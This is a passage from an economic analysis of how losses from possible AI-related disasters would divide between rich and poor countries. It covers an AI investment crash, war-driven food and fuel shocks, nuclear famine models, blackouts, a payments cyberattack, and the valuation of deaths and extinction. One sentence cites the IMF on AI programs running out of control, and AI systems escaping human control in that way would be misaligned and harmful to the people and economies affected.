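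Dennig and colleagues cite an estimate of ξ = 0.4 for tropical storms and think ξ is probably below 1 for climate damage in general, but they say numerical estimates are scarce. Their experiment varies losses within regions, so it can't show whether Chad would lose a larger share than Canada. None of this evidence concerns recessions.

### What happened in 2009 and 2020

The financial crisis of 2008–09 is the closest precedent for a crash in AI investment, since it began in the financial markets of rich countries. In 2009 output fell by more than 3% in advanced economies and grew by nearly 3% in emerging and developing economies as a group. A growing economy still loses if it would otherwise have grown faster, and over the previous decade the two groups had averaged roughly 2.5% and 6% growth a year. Advanced economies therefore fell short of their average by about 6 percentage points, and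 the others by about 3. Rich countries lost the larger share by either measure, as in pattern C, though by a smaller margin.

This had not reversed a decade later. Many of the countries that had banking crises, most of them rich, were still producing well below their earlier trend. The number of people in extreme poverty continued to fall through the crisis, largely because China and India kept growing. Anyone who expects a global slump to follow pattern B needs to explain why this one didn't.

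COVID-19 hit production more evenly. In 2020 output fell by about 4% in advanced economies and 2% in emerging and developing ones. Just before the pandemic, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast growth of 1.6% and 4.4%, so both groups fell about 6 percentage points short, which is close to pattern A.

The greater losses of the poor are much clearer in household incomes than in output. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that the poorest 40% of the world's people lost an average of 4% of their income in 2020, twice the percentage lost by the richest 20%. About 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty, the largest rise in a single year since 1990. Government support explains much of the difference between output and incomes. Rich governments borrowed enormous sums to replace lost wages, but few poor countries could borrow on that scale. In the United States, household income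 after tax rose in 2020 even though output fell.

Equity weights apply to consumption, and household income is a better guide to consumption than output is. Measured by household income, the first year of the pandemic looks like a mild pattern B. The poverty count is weaker evidence because it depends on how many people were living just above the poverty line, so a rich country can lose a tenth of its income without adding anyone to the count.

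Within a few years, rich economies had recovered most of their losses, and US output had overtaken its pre-pandemic forecast. Many low-income countries were still below their forecasts. The IMF had predicted in 2021 that the lasting damage would be worse in developing countries, the opposite of what happened after 2008–09. Only six years have passed, and the energy shock from the war in the Middle East will make the pandemic's ten-year effects hard to isolate.

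Both comparisons also rely on group averages that China and India dominate. Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022 and had severe shortages of fuel and medicine, but this hardly changed the average for emerging economies.

### How an AI slump would reach poor countries

An AI-driven slump could start with investors losing confidence in the returns from AI. In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank puts the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest cloud companies at more than $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

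In a "circular" deal, a company invests in an AI firm that promises to buy from it in return, so if the AI firm fails, the company loses both its investment and a customer. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Together, the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

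In January 2026 the IMF warned that lower expectations of AI could reduce investment and set off an abrupt market correction, which would spread beyond AI companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* puts the loss at roughly 0.4 percentage points of growth. By October the IMF had a harsher scenario, in which AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. This would lower world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 points, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The IMF doesn't say how likely this scenario is. It adds that AI programs running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack carried out with them, could also destroy confidence. An incident with modest direct damage might therefore cause a much larger financial loss.

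In 2025, 1.3% of world output was about $1.5 trillion. The $15.6 trillion disaster in the illustrative world takes a share of the economy about 15 times as large. The 1.3% scenario is better evidence of where losses would start than of how severe a catastrophe might be.

The losses would start mostly in richer places. In the October scenario, US investment falls, Asian exporters lose sales and share prices plunge. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, and an AI crash would threaten much of that gain. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for AI equipment, and that 32 countries account for 95% of global growth. Many low-income countries have little connection to the technology cycle, according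 to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). They have gained little from the boom, so they have little to lose directly when it ends.

Capital flight could still spread the slump to poor countries. The Dow Jones report quotes the Bank of England's warning that, in a severe shock, investors who lose money on shares might also sell in other markets, including those for government debt. Poor countries can be especially vulnerable to this because much of their foreign money can leave quickly. The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* finds that foreign investment funds and other nonbank investors in emerging markets react more strongly to global risk than resident investors do, and that recent capital flows have favoured bonds over shares and direct investment. Investors can sell bonds much faster than direct investments such as factories.

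When foreign investors leave a country, its currency usually falls and imports become more expensive. In April 2026, the IMF described this effect in the energy shock, with falling currencies making food and fuel even more expensive for developing countries that import them. An AI slump, by contrast, might lower oil prices by weakening demand, which would help importers such as Kenya and hurt exporters such as Nigeria.

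The effect of a crash on developing countries' debt costs is hard to predict. A developing country pays the interest rate on safe bonds plus a premium for the risk of lending to it. The Bank of England suspects that AI investment is helping to push up interest rates worldwide, so a crash could lower the safe rate. The dollar also weakens in the IMF's scenario, which would make dollar debts easier to repay. But the risk premium would probably rise, and it could rise a lot because it is low now. Vamvakidis and Wu report that developing countries' yields have risen while the gap between them and rich countries' yields remains fairly narrow. Recent shocks have also used up much of these countries' capacity to absorb stress. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports the IMF's concern that more countries are being left behind and are vulnerable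 to rising debt.

Higher yields raise governments' interest costs gradually, because governments replace old loans only as they fall due. If a government owes 60% of its country's yearly output, refinances a fifth of that debt each year, and faces yields 5 percentage points higher than before, its extra interest comes to 0.6% of output in the first year and 3% by the fifth. Many poor countries' governments spend less than 3% of output on health. The extra interest would barely show in a comparison of countries' losses after one year, but could account for most of the difference after ten.

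Exports of services could suffer whether AI disappoints or succeeds. If it disappoints, foreign clients cut their budgets, but call centres in the Philippines and software firms in India keep some work that AI would otherwise have taken. If it succeeds so fast that displaced workers stop spending, as in the simulations of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, those firms lose the work permanently. Redistribution could make up for the lost demand, but the Philippine government could not easily tax the American companies whose software had replaced Filipino workers.

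Remittances, the money that migrants send home, have held up better than forecasters feared. They fell by about 5% in 2009 and by less than 2% in 2020, a year for which the World Bank had predicted a drop of around 20%. Migrants often cut their own spending before they cut what they send, but a long slump with permanent job losses would make that harder to sustain. Some countries depend heavily on the money. In Nepal, for example, remittances equal roughly a quarter of output, so a 10% fall would reduce national income by about 2.5%.

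Aid matters mostly to the poorest countries and depends on the budgets of rich ones. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. In 2020 rich governments could afford to support both their own unemployed and foreign aid, but if they have to choose, they will probably cut aid.

An energy shock affects poor countries much more directly than a financial crash does. In the severe scenario of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026), damage to energy infrastructure cuts world growth to about 2%, and the impact on emerging and developing economies is almost twice that on advanced ones. That resembles pattern B, in which the lower two groups together lose 27% of their consumption and the richest loses 13%. In response to the milder shock that had already happened, the IMF lowered its 2026 growth forecast for emerging and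 developing economies by 0.3 points but barely changed its forecast for advanced ones. An AI disaster that disrupted food or power supplies would probably look more like this than like the 2008–09 financial crash.

### One year and ten years after a crash

One year after a crash in AI investment, losses would probably resemble pattern C, because the boom's investment, profits and exports are concentrated in the United States and the richer parts of Asia. The closest precedent, 2009, also supports this expectation. The main doubt is whether rich governments would replace lost incomes as generously as they did in 2020. If they did, consumption could follow pattern A or a mild B even while output followed C, but they have less fiscal room to do so now.

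The best guess for losses after ten years lies between A and B, but it is weak. The only completed ten-year record, from the 2008–09 crisis, still favours C. But many poor countries entered that crisis with low debts after a round of debt relief, and a huge Chinese stimulus soon revived demand for their exports. In 2026 they have higher debts and thinner reserves. Slowly rising interest costs and the harm to children who leave school or go hungry would add to their losses after financial markets had recovered. All of this evidence comes from slumps of a few per cent of output, so any estimate of how a 20% loss would divide is an extrapolation.

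The uncertainty about later years matters because a long slump can do most of its damage after the first year. Suppose the illustrative world loses 20% of its consumption in the first year, in pattern C, and 5% in each of the next nine. Ignoring growth and discounting, the total loss is $50.7 trillion, of which $35.1 trillion falls in the later years. With η = 1 and fixed weights, the weighted loss is 18% higher than the dollar loss if the later losses follow pattern B (with each group's percentage cut to a quarter), and 13% lower if they follow pattern A.

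## War and infrastructure failure: who loses how much

A financial crash harms people by reducing their incomes. Wars and infrastructure failures can also cut off food, water or medical care, so even people with money may be unable to buy them. Who loses most then depends partly on a country's geography, what it grows and how fast it can make repairs. No AI system has yet started a war or caused a months-long blackout, so applying evidence from past wars and outages to AI means assuming that such disasters do much the same harm whatever causes them.

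### Where the fighting is

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 economies going back to 1870. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the armies fight falls almost 10% below its earlier trend, and consumer prices rise about 20%. A country whose prewar imports from the war zone equaled 3% of its output loses about 2% of output. Countries that share no border with the war zone and hardly trade with it lose almost nothing. Countries that send troops to fight elsewhere don't lose output on average either, presumably because military spending makes up for lost trade.

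Some wars are far more destructive than average. Ukraine's output fell by nearly 30% in 2022. The Kiel Institute's *Price of War* (2024) projected that by 2026 the country would have lost about $120 billion of output in total and more than $950 billion of buildings, machines and other capital. Its annual output before the invasion was about $200 billion.

Direct damage from war doesn't consistently fall on either poor or rich countries. A war over Taiwan would do most of its damage in prosperous economies, while a war between India and Pakistan would do most of its damage in much poorer ones. Output is an imperfect guide to wartime living standards, because a government can keep factories busy making weapons while people eat less. Federle and colleagues don't have enough data on private consumption to measure this. Casualties may matter more than lost output or consumption. In wars between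 states, the dead, wounded, missing and captured average 3.5% of the prewar population of the country where the fighting takes place.

### Food, fuel and fertiliser after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine affected most countries through higher prices. The two countries had supplied about 12% of the calories traded worldwide in 2021, according to the UN food agency's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025* (FAO, 2025). The war held up grain exports from the Black Sea. It also raised the price of natural gas, and therefore of nitrogen fertiliser, which is made from gas.

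*Global Impact of the War in Ukraine*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), describes how these increases reinforce each other. Expensive fuel and fertiliser raise farmers' costs and reduce yields, which makes food more expensive. Higher prices also push up interest rates and weaken developing countries' currencies, which starts the cycle again. Many of these countries had little capacity to absorb these increases. FSIN's *The impact of the war in Ukraine on global food crises* (2023) notes that they were already dealing with growing debt and high inflation after the pandemic.

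Between January 2022 and January 2023, food prices rose by 25.2% in low-income countries, compared with a world median of 13.6%. But the increase wasn't always larger in poorer places. In lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Nigeria, food prices rose by 11.8%, while food inflation in the euro area peaked at 15.7%.

Rich and poor groups differ more consistently in the share of their spending that goes to food. Suppose food takes up 12% of spending in the rich group of the illustrative three-group world, 30% in the middle group and 50% in the poor group, and food prices rise by 25% everywhere. If nobody changes what they buy, the increase costs the groups 3%, 7.5% and 12.5% of their consumption. The weighting ratio at η = 1 is then 1.58, slightly higher than the 1.46 of pattern B, even though everyone faces the same price increase.

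This calculation overstates the loss, because people switch to cheaper foods and farmers earn more for what they sell. The farmers' gain is limited, though, because smallholders and farm labourers often buy more food than they sell, and FAO finds that they typically lose more from higher prices than they gain.

Arndt, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *The Ukraine war and rising commodity prices*, estimated the effects in 19 developing countries. They built an economic model of each country with 15 groups of households and entered the changes in world prices between mid-2021 and April 2022. Over that period, the price of crude oil rose by almost half and the prices of wheat and palm oil by two thirds, while the price of fertiliser more than doubled.

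Output fell by less than 1% in 13 of the 19 countries. Household consumption fell in all of them, and by more than output, because many families paid higher prices while earning less. In the models, 27.2 million more people fall below the poverty line of $1.90 a day and 22.3 million more become undernourished. Fuel and fertiliser did most to increase poverty, and food prices did most to increase hunger.

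In the model, the poverty rate rose by 7.6 percentage points in Myanmar but by less than one in Ghana and Uganda. Egypt's output hardly changed because it exports gas and fertiliser, but 1.8 million more Egyptians fell into poverty and 13.5 million had worse diets. An estimate based on national output would have left out nearly all of this harm.

Arndt and colleagues calculated what would happen if prices stayed at their April 2022 level and governments did nothing, but many prices soon fell. Part of the increase came before the invasion, when China restricted its fertiliser exports, so the war didn't cause all of the harm.

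*The Russia–Ukraine war disproportionately threatens the nutrition security of developing countries* gives a much higher figure of 67 million more undernourished people worldwide after nine months of war, with low-income countries affected worst. Its baseline, in which 3.15% of the world's people would be undernourished without the war, is hard to reconcile with FAO's estimates for recent years, which are above 8%.

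FAO's own data show that world hunger rose sharply from 2019 to 2021 and then declined slightly, during the period when the models predict millions more hungry people. The decline doesn't necessarily contradict the models, because they compare the war with a world without the price rise, where hunger might have fallen faster as countries recovered from the pandemic. Still, it is a reason to treat the larger predictions with caution.

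The poorest places also largely missed the recovery. The number of Africans who can't afford a healthy diet rose from 864 million in 2019 to 1 billion in 2024. In low-income countries as a group, the number has been rising since 2017, so the war is at most one of the causes.

Some of this harm is fatal or permanent. FAO associates a 10% rise in food prices with a 4.8% to 6.1% increase in severe wasting (dangerously low weight for height) among children under five.

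The war in the Middle East has produced a second shock of the same kind. In July 2026, after the Strait of Hormuz reopened, UNCTAD warned that developing countries still faced months of high food and fuel prices (Paul, *Developing countries face prolonged food, fuel price shock despite Hormuz reopening*). By October, a UN official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks on a plan for fertiliser shipments (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). If a war that AI helped to start closed an important trade route, it would probably harm developing countries in the same way, and this part of the damage would resemble pattern B.

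### Famine after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could cause famine far from the fighting. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and a less severe outcome.

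The higher estimates come from several models used in sequence. A climate model estimates how a given quantity of soot changes temperature, rain and sunlight. Crop and fishery models estimate the resulting harvests and catches. National food statistics then give the calories available in the second year after the war, by which time people have eaten the stored food. The table shows four of the scenarios, for a world population of 6.7 billion.

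| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons | Deaths from the blasts | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | US and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. It also assumes that each country gives a bare minimum of food to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses.

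The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. Even with no war and normal harvests, halting the food trade would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough food from their own country. That is more than in the smallest war scenario, where people make up part of the shortfall by eating animal feed. If people ate all the feed crops, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. A war that produced that much soot could therefore starve 2.5 billion people or hardly anyone, depending on how the survivors used and shared the food.

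Cold does the most harm in the north, where growing seasons are already short. With 27 million tonnes of soot and no change in how people use animal feed, available calories fall by 83% in Russia, 64% in China and 62% in the United States, but by only 2% in India. A war between India and Pakistan could reduce food supplies far more in the United States than in India. India would still suffer the blasts, fires and contamination, which these percentages do not include.

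Rich countries have a large advantage because they feed a lot of grain to animals. In the smallest scenario, giving half of this grain to people would leave Americans with 71% more calories than before the war and Indians with about 1% fewer. With 27 million tonnes of soot, the same change would reduce the American calorie loss from 62% to 33%. With 150 million tonnes, hardly any feed would grow, and most countries could not keep most of their people alive. Australia would do best because its wheat would survive relatively well, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most.

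Harvest losses after a medium-sized nuclear war would be largest in northern countries, several of them rich, but deaths need not follow the same pattern. African and Middle Eastern countries that depend on imported food would do badly without trade, even if their own crops held up. Keeping trade open might not save their poorest people either, because northern countries that had lost their harvests would bid for tropical crops, and many Africans could not match their offers.

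### How a blackout spreads

Most other services depend on electricity, though many can keep going for a while without it. Phone masts have batteries that last for hours, but once the batteries run down, people can't pay by card or call an ambulance. Water pumps and treatment plants stop unless they have generators. Hospitals usually have them, but they need deliveries of diesel, and many fuel depots need electricity to load a lorry. A failure in communications or payments can also disrupt the electricity supply if a power company can't direct its repair crews or pay for fuel.

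When the power fails, electric irrigation pumps stop immediately. Irrigated land is about 20% of the world's cultivated land and grows 40% of its food. Fertiliser and pesticide factories stop too, which affects the following harvests. The damage can last for years if large transformers are destroyed, because they are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). Repairs would probably be quicker after a cyberattack that disabled software but left the equipment intact.

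### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues asked what would happen to farming if the whole world lost electricity and industry. They list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

The study first fitted a statistical model to yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat from around 2010 in small grid squares across the world. The model relates yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, as well as to climate and soil. The study then reduced the farming inputs in two stages. In the first year, powered irrigation stops and supplies of fertiliser and pesticides drop by about 90%, but existing diesel keeps tractors running. From the second year, there is no diesel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide, and farmers use animals instead of tractors.

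World yields of wheat and corn both end up 48% lower, soybeans 42% and rice 35%. The regional results support the idea that farming with more industrial inputs loses more. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and almost 48% from the second year on. Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. Averaged over these two phases, Asia loses 32% and Africa about 26%. Losses in parts of Central Europe reach 75%. Losses follow input use more closely than income, and intensively farmed parts of India, China and Indonesia also lose heavily.

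The model probably exaggerates the difference between Africa and North America. It can't reproduce very low yields, and sometimes predicts that poor land would produce more after the catastrophe than it does now. Moersdorf and colleagues count those cases as no change, so the model is likely to understate losses on the least productive farms. They also dropped many African grid squares for lack of data. But the direction of the result is believable, because losing access to fertiliser doesn't reduce yields on farms that have never used it.

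A country that loses a smaller share of its harvest than another can still end up with less to eat if it depends on imports. Suppose one country grows 80% of the food it eats and imports the rest. If it loses 26% of its harvest and half its imports, it has 69% of what it used to eat. Another country grows 150% of what it eats and exports the surplus. If it loses 48% of its harvest and stops exporting, it still has 78% of what it used to eat. World food reserves would cover only four to seven months, so importers could not wait long for trade to recover.

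### A cyberattack on payments

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled a cyberattack that disables a major payments system (Lloyd's 2023). The world loses $3.5 trillion of output over five years, averaged across three levels of severity, and $16 trillion at the worst level. The United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion, Japan $200 billion, and all of Africa $41.6 billion.

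Lloyd's gives these losses only in dollars. They equal about 4% of the United States' 2023 output of about $28 trillion, 2.6% of China's $18 trillion, nearly 5% of Japan's $4.2 trillion and 1.4% of Africa's nearly $3 trillion. These unequal shares fit the direction of pattern C, and equity weights at η = 1 would make the total smaller.

The result partly reflects how Lloyd's built the scenario. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's judged each country's exposure by its e-commerce, financial services and financial markets. Those measures could miss much of the danger in Kenya, where many people without bank accounts keep their money on their phones. The scenario also covers only 107 countries, which may lower Africa's total.

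The stated odds are unclear too. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean about a 16% chance over five years. The ambiguity affects the expected cost but not each country's share of the loss.

### Dependence on technology against the capacity to repair

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, in what Lloyd's describes as the most notable cyberattack on a power supply. Engineers restored power within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. Restoring a more automated grid, with fewer people who knew how to run it manually, might have taken longer. Countries with frequent blackouts also have some protection. Many Nigerian businesses, for example, own generators, although they might run out of fuel in a long outage.

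Puerto Rico fared much worse after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Its power company was bankrupt and had neglected its lines, and some customers waited about eleven months for electricity. The government first counted 64 deaths but later accepted an estimate of 2,975. Interrupted medical care contributed to many of them, but the storm itself also did great damage, so the outage can't account for the whole toll. Puerto Rico had help from the US government. A country such as Malawi would have to compete for transformers and engineers with much less money, and in a worldwide disaster it would be competing with the United States. Its government would also struggle to replace lost wages, which rich governments managed to do in 2020.

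How long an outage lasts largely determines which of these effects is stronger. If a rich country loses three times as large a share of its output each week as a poor one, the poor country still loses the larger share overall if its outage lasts more than three times as long. Dependence on technology is likely to matter more in failures lasting from hours to a few weeks, so rich countries lose the larger share, mostly as income. Over several months, repair capacity and reserves matter more, so poor countries would probably lose the larger share, and more of the harm would be deaths.

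Even rich countries could not use their wealth to recover quickly from a worldwide infrastructure failure lasting years. Their farms would lose a larger share of output than farms in poorer countries, but countries that rely on imported food might still suffer more hunger.

### The likely direction of unequal damage

The table includes the financial crash for comparison. The ratings describe how well the evidence supports a direction for an AI disaster of each type. Every row is extrapolated from events or models that didn't involve AI.

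| Disaster | Likely direction of unequal damage | Strength of evidence | Deaths or income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in AI investment, after one year | Richer countries lose the larger share | Moderate: inferred from 2009 | Income |
| Crash in AI investment, after ten years | Equal shares, or larger ones for poorer countries | Weak: the one complete record points the other way | Income |
| War, where the fighting is | Depends on location more than income | Strong for output, from 150 years of wars | Both, with deaths dominating in the worst wars |
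| War, through food, fuel and fertiliser prices | Poorer countries lose the larger share | Moderate: inferred from Ukraine and Hormuz | Mostly income, with some deaths from malnutrition |
| Nuclear war with heavy soot | Northern countries lose most of their harvests, and poor food importers may also starve | Weak: models only, and scientists dispute the soot | Deaths |
| Payments or communications down for days or weeks | Richer countries lose the larger share | Weak: inferred from one scenario | Income |
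| Power lost for months | Poorer countries lose the larger share | Weak: inferred largely from Puerto Rico | Deaths |
| Industry lost worldwide for years | Richer regions lose more of their harvests, but poor food importers may go hungrier | Moderate for harvests, weak for hunger | Deaths |

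## Putting deaths and extinction on the same scale as lost income

A financial crash mostly destroys income, while a nuclear famine mostly kills people. Ranking such disasters, or comparing them with extinction, requires a common unit for deaths and lost consumption. Economists derive one from how people handle small risks to their own lives. This method works tolerably well within one country, but less well across a world where some people live on twenty times as much as others.

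### From small risks to a year of life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The example comes from *The Use of Average Damages*, part of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

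The $1 million figure in the example is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not a sum for which anyone has agreed to die. It becomes less reliable as the risks grow. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* limits the concept to small changes in risk and reports that economists disagree about large ones. Some think the usual figure is too high for large risks, since people can give up only so much of their wealth for safety. Others think it is too low, because people would demand a great deal of compensation before accepting a large risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be far outside the range of the evidence.

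Jones works with years of life. He starts from a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years, which comes to roughly $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In symbols, the value of a life-year is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year on consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by c gives the value in years of consumption.

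The formula requires a zero point for utility, which equity weights don't. When people survive a disaster, only the difference between their utility before and after matters, so adding a constant to everybody's utility changes nothing. But a death replaces a person's utility with the utility of being dead, which Jones sets at zero. He therefore adds a constant, ū, to the utility function and chooses it so that v equals 6 at $40,000, and everything that follows about extinction depends on that constant.

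Counting lives and counting life-years can give quite different totals. The OECD cites a calculation that values the average American COVID-19 death at $10.63 million if every life has the same value, but at $4.47 million if every remaining year of life does, because so many of the victims were old. For a food crisis that killed small children, counting life-years would give the higher total.

### How the value of life changes with income

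With log utility, v(c) equals ū plus the logarithm of consumption, so it rises slowly as people get richer. American consumption would have to increase 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. At η = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough. Jones uses this difference to explain why a planner with bounded utility accepts so much less risk of extinction.

The dollar value of a year is v multiplied by c, so it rises faster than v as c rises. The income elasticity of the value of life, ε, is the percentage by which the dollar value rises when income rises by 1%. At ε = 1, someone with a twentieth of another person's income values their own life at a twentieth as many dollars.

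The best current evidence is an OECD review of 276 studies in 49 countries, which EAERE's *Evaluating the economic benefits of environmental policies that save lives* (2025) calls the largest ever attempted. Its main estimate of the elasticity ε is about 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. The elasticity seems to be higher in poorer countries. Estimates for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.16 to 2.14, while those for rich countries vary too widely to be very useful.

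Earlier work found a similar pattern. In *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated ε at between 0.5 and 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Using surveys that ask people directly what they would pay, they estimated it at about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2018).

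The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends using an income elasticity (ε) of 1, and testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poor ones. The choice matters a lot at the extremes of income. Starting from the average for low- and middle-income countries, the value of a life in Tanzania is about $240,000 at ε = 1 and $127,000 at ε = 1.5. The OECD's figure for the United States is $8.5 million. The Tanzanian figures are extrapolations, because most of the studies took place in richer countries.

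There is even less evidence on how the value changes as one country grows richer. Surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3, while a pair of Czech surveys five years apart implies 0.77. That gap is a problem for models of AI growth, which would raise incomes over time. People in China may simply have become more concerned about safety, regardless of their incomes.

### The 1995 dispute over the price of a life

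A draft chapter of the IPCC's second assessment report drew objections in 1995 because it valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) reports that India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory" and wanted it removed from the process. The IPCC dropped the proposal during its review, and the summary that governments negotiated implicitly rejected it.

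The critics published their own calculation, *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995). It valued every life at $1.5 million, a figure from the economist Samuel Fankhauser, whose work the draft relied on. Meyer and Cooper belonged to the Global Commons Institute, a small British campaign group. Their main technical objection was that the chapter measured what people would pay to avoid harm, which depends on how much money they have, when it should have measured the compensation they would demand for accepting the harm, which does not depend on their money.

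Meyer and Cooper concluded that climate damage in 2050 would equal 12% to 130% of world output, compared with 1.5% to 2% in the draft. Equal values of life account for only part of that gap. They also applied rich-country prices to every other kind of damage, assumed a wider range of temperatures, and added deaths from malaria and malnutrition.

Fankhauser, Richard Tol and David Pearce, three of the economists whose work was being criticized, replied in 1997. They kept the unequal valuations but multiplied each one by an equity weight before adding them up. If the value of life is proportional to income and η = 1, the weights cancel the differences in valuation, and every life counts equally. In the illustrative three-group world, a rich person's life might be valued at $10 million and a poor person's at $500,000. With world-mean consumption as the reference, the weights are 0.244 and 4.875,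 and both lives come to $2.44 million.

A single average value for everybody, which many of the critics wanted, is therefore equivalent to equity weighting with η = 1, as the IPCC accepted in its next assessment. *When All Lives Matter Equally* (Farrow 2021) states the general rule that fixing one value for all implicitly weights people by income, with η equal to ε. However, the 1997 paper also found that some weights lower the total damage, and that some defensible views of welfare are incompatible with a common value.

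Each side was right about some decisions, depending on who gains from them. Bressler and Heal imagine a charity that builds roads in the Congo and values traffic deaths at the German rate, 87 times the Congolese one. It would hardly ever build a road, even when the Congolese would have accepted the risk of traffic deaths in exchange for one. But a charity that could save lives anywhere in the world would be wrong to use values that differ by country, because it would work almost entirely in rich countries.

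Greenhouse gases are closer to the second case, since the people who burn the fuel are mostly not the people who die. AI growth is probably somewhere in between. Poor countries would get some of the benefits, but they have little say in whether anyone takes the risk, and nobody has promised to compensate them. That is a reason not to use the unweighted values for a global AI disaster. The OECD still recommends different values for different countries by default. It leaves out equity weighting because it sees no agreement on whether or how to do it, though it accepts that a single value may suit policies that affect many countries. Anyone who put its country figures straight into an estimate of AI risk would be valuing deaths the way the 1995 chapter did.

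### When the two inequalities don't cancel

The value of a life is proportional to c^ε, where c is income, and the equity weight is proportional to c^(−η), so a death counts in proportion to c^(ε−η) after weighting. The table gives the weighted value of a poor person's death as a multiple of a rich person's in the three-group world, where the rich have 20 times the income of the poor.

| Inequality aversion | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
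|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 (no weights) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| η = 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| η = 1.4 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| η = 2 | 89 | 20 | 4.5 |

Bressler and Heal treat η = ε as the standard case. The evidence does support overlapping ranges for the two numbers, but different values within the overlap can give very different answers. With ε = 1 and the US government's former η of 1.4, a poor person's death counts for more than three rich people's deaths. If ε is instead 1.5, which the OECD considers plausible for poorer countries, a poor person's death counts for less than one rich person's.

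Some readers will accept that a poor person's lost dollar should count for more than a rich person's, but object to counting a poor person's death as 20 times a rich person's. They have to give up either a high η or the idea that one formula can value both money and lives.

An analyst who applies equity weights to a uniform value of life corrects for income twice. At η = 1, this would count the poor person's death 20 times as heavily as the rich person's. For this reason, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 told US agencies not to apply equity weights to uniform values of life.

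### Extinction in the three-group world

Extinction ends everyone's life and consumption at once, so the loss for one year is the sum of what that year of life would have been worth to each person. The next table shows this calculation with log utility and v = 6 at $40,000. Under log utility, v(c) and u(c) are equal, so the first column is both a person's utility and the value of a life-year in years of consumption. The weighted total uses η = 1 and world-mean consumption as the reference.

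| Group | Utility per person | Value of a life-year | Group total, plain dollars | Group total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (1 billion) | 6.00 | $240,000 | $240 trillion | $58.5 trillion |
| Middle (4 billion) | 4.39 | $35,100 | $140.5 trillion | $171 trillion |
| Poor (3 billion) | 3.00 | $6,000 | $18 trillion | $88 trillion |
| World | 32.6 billion in all | | $398.5 trillion | $318 trillion |

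Equity weights lower the cost of extinction by about a fifth, although they raise the cost of most disasters that hit poor people. As with income losses, when η = 1 the weights raise a total if poorer people lose a larger multiple of their consumption and lower it if richer people do. In an extinction, a rich person loses the equivalent of six years' consumption and a poor person three.

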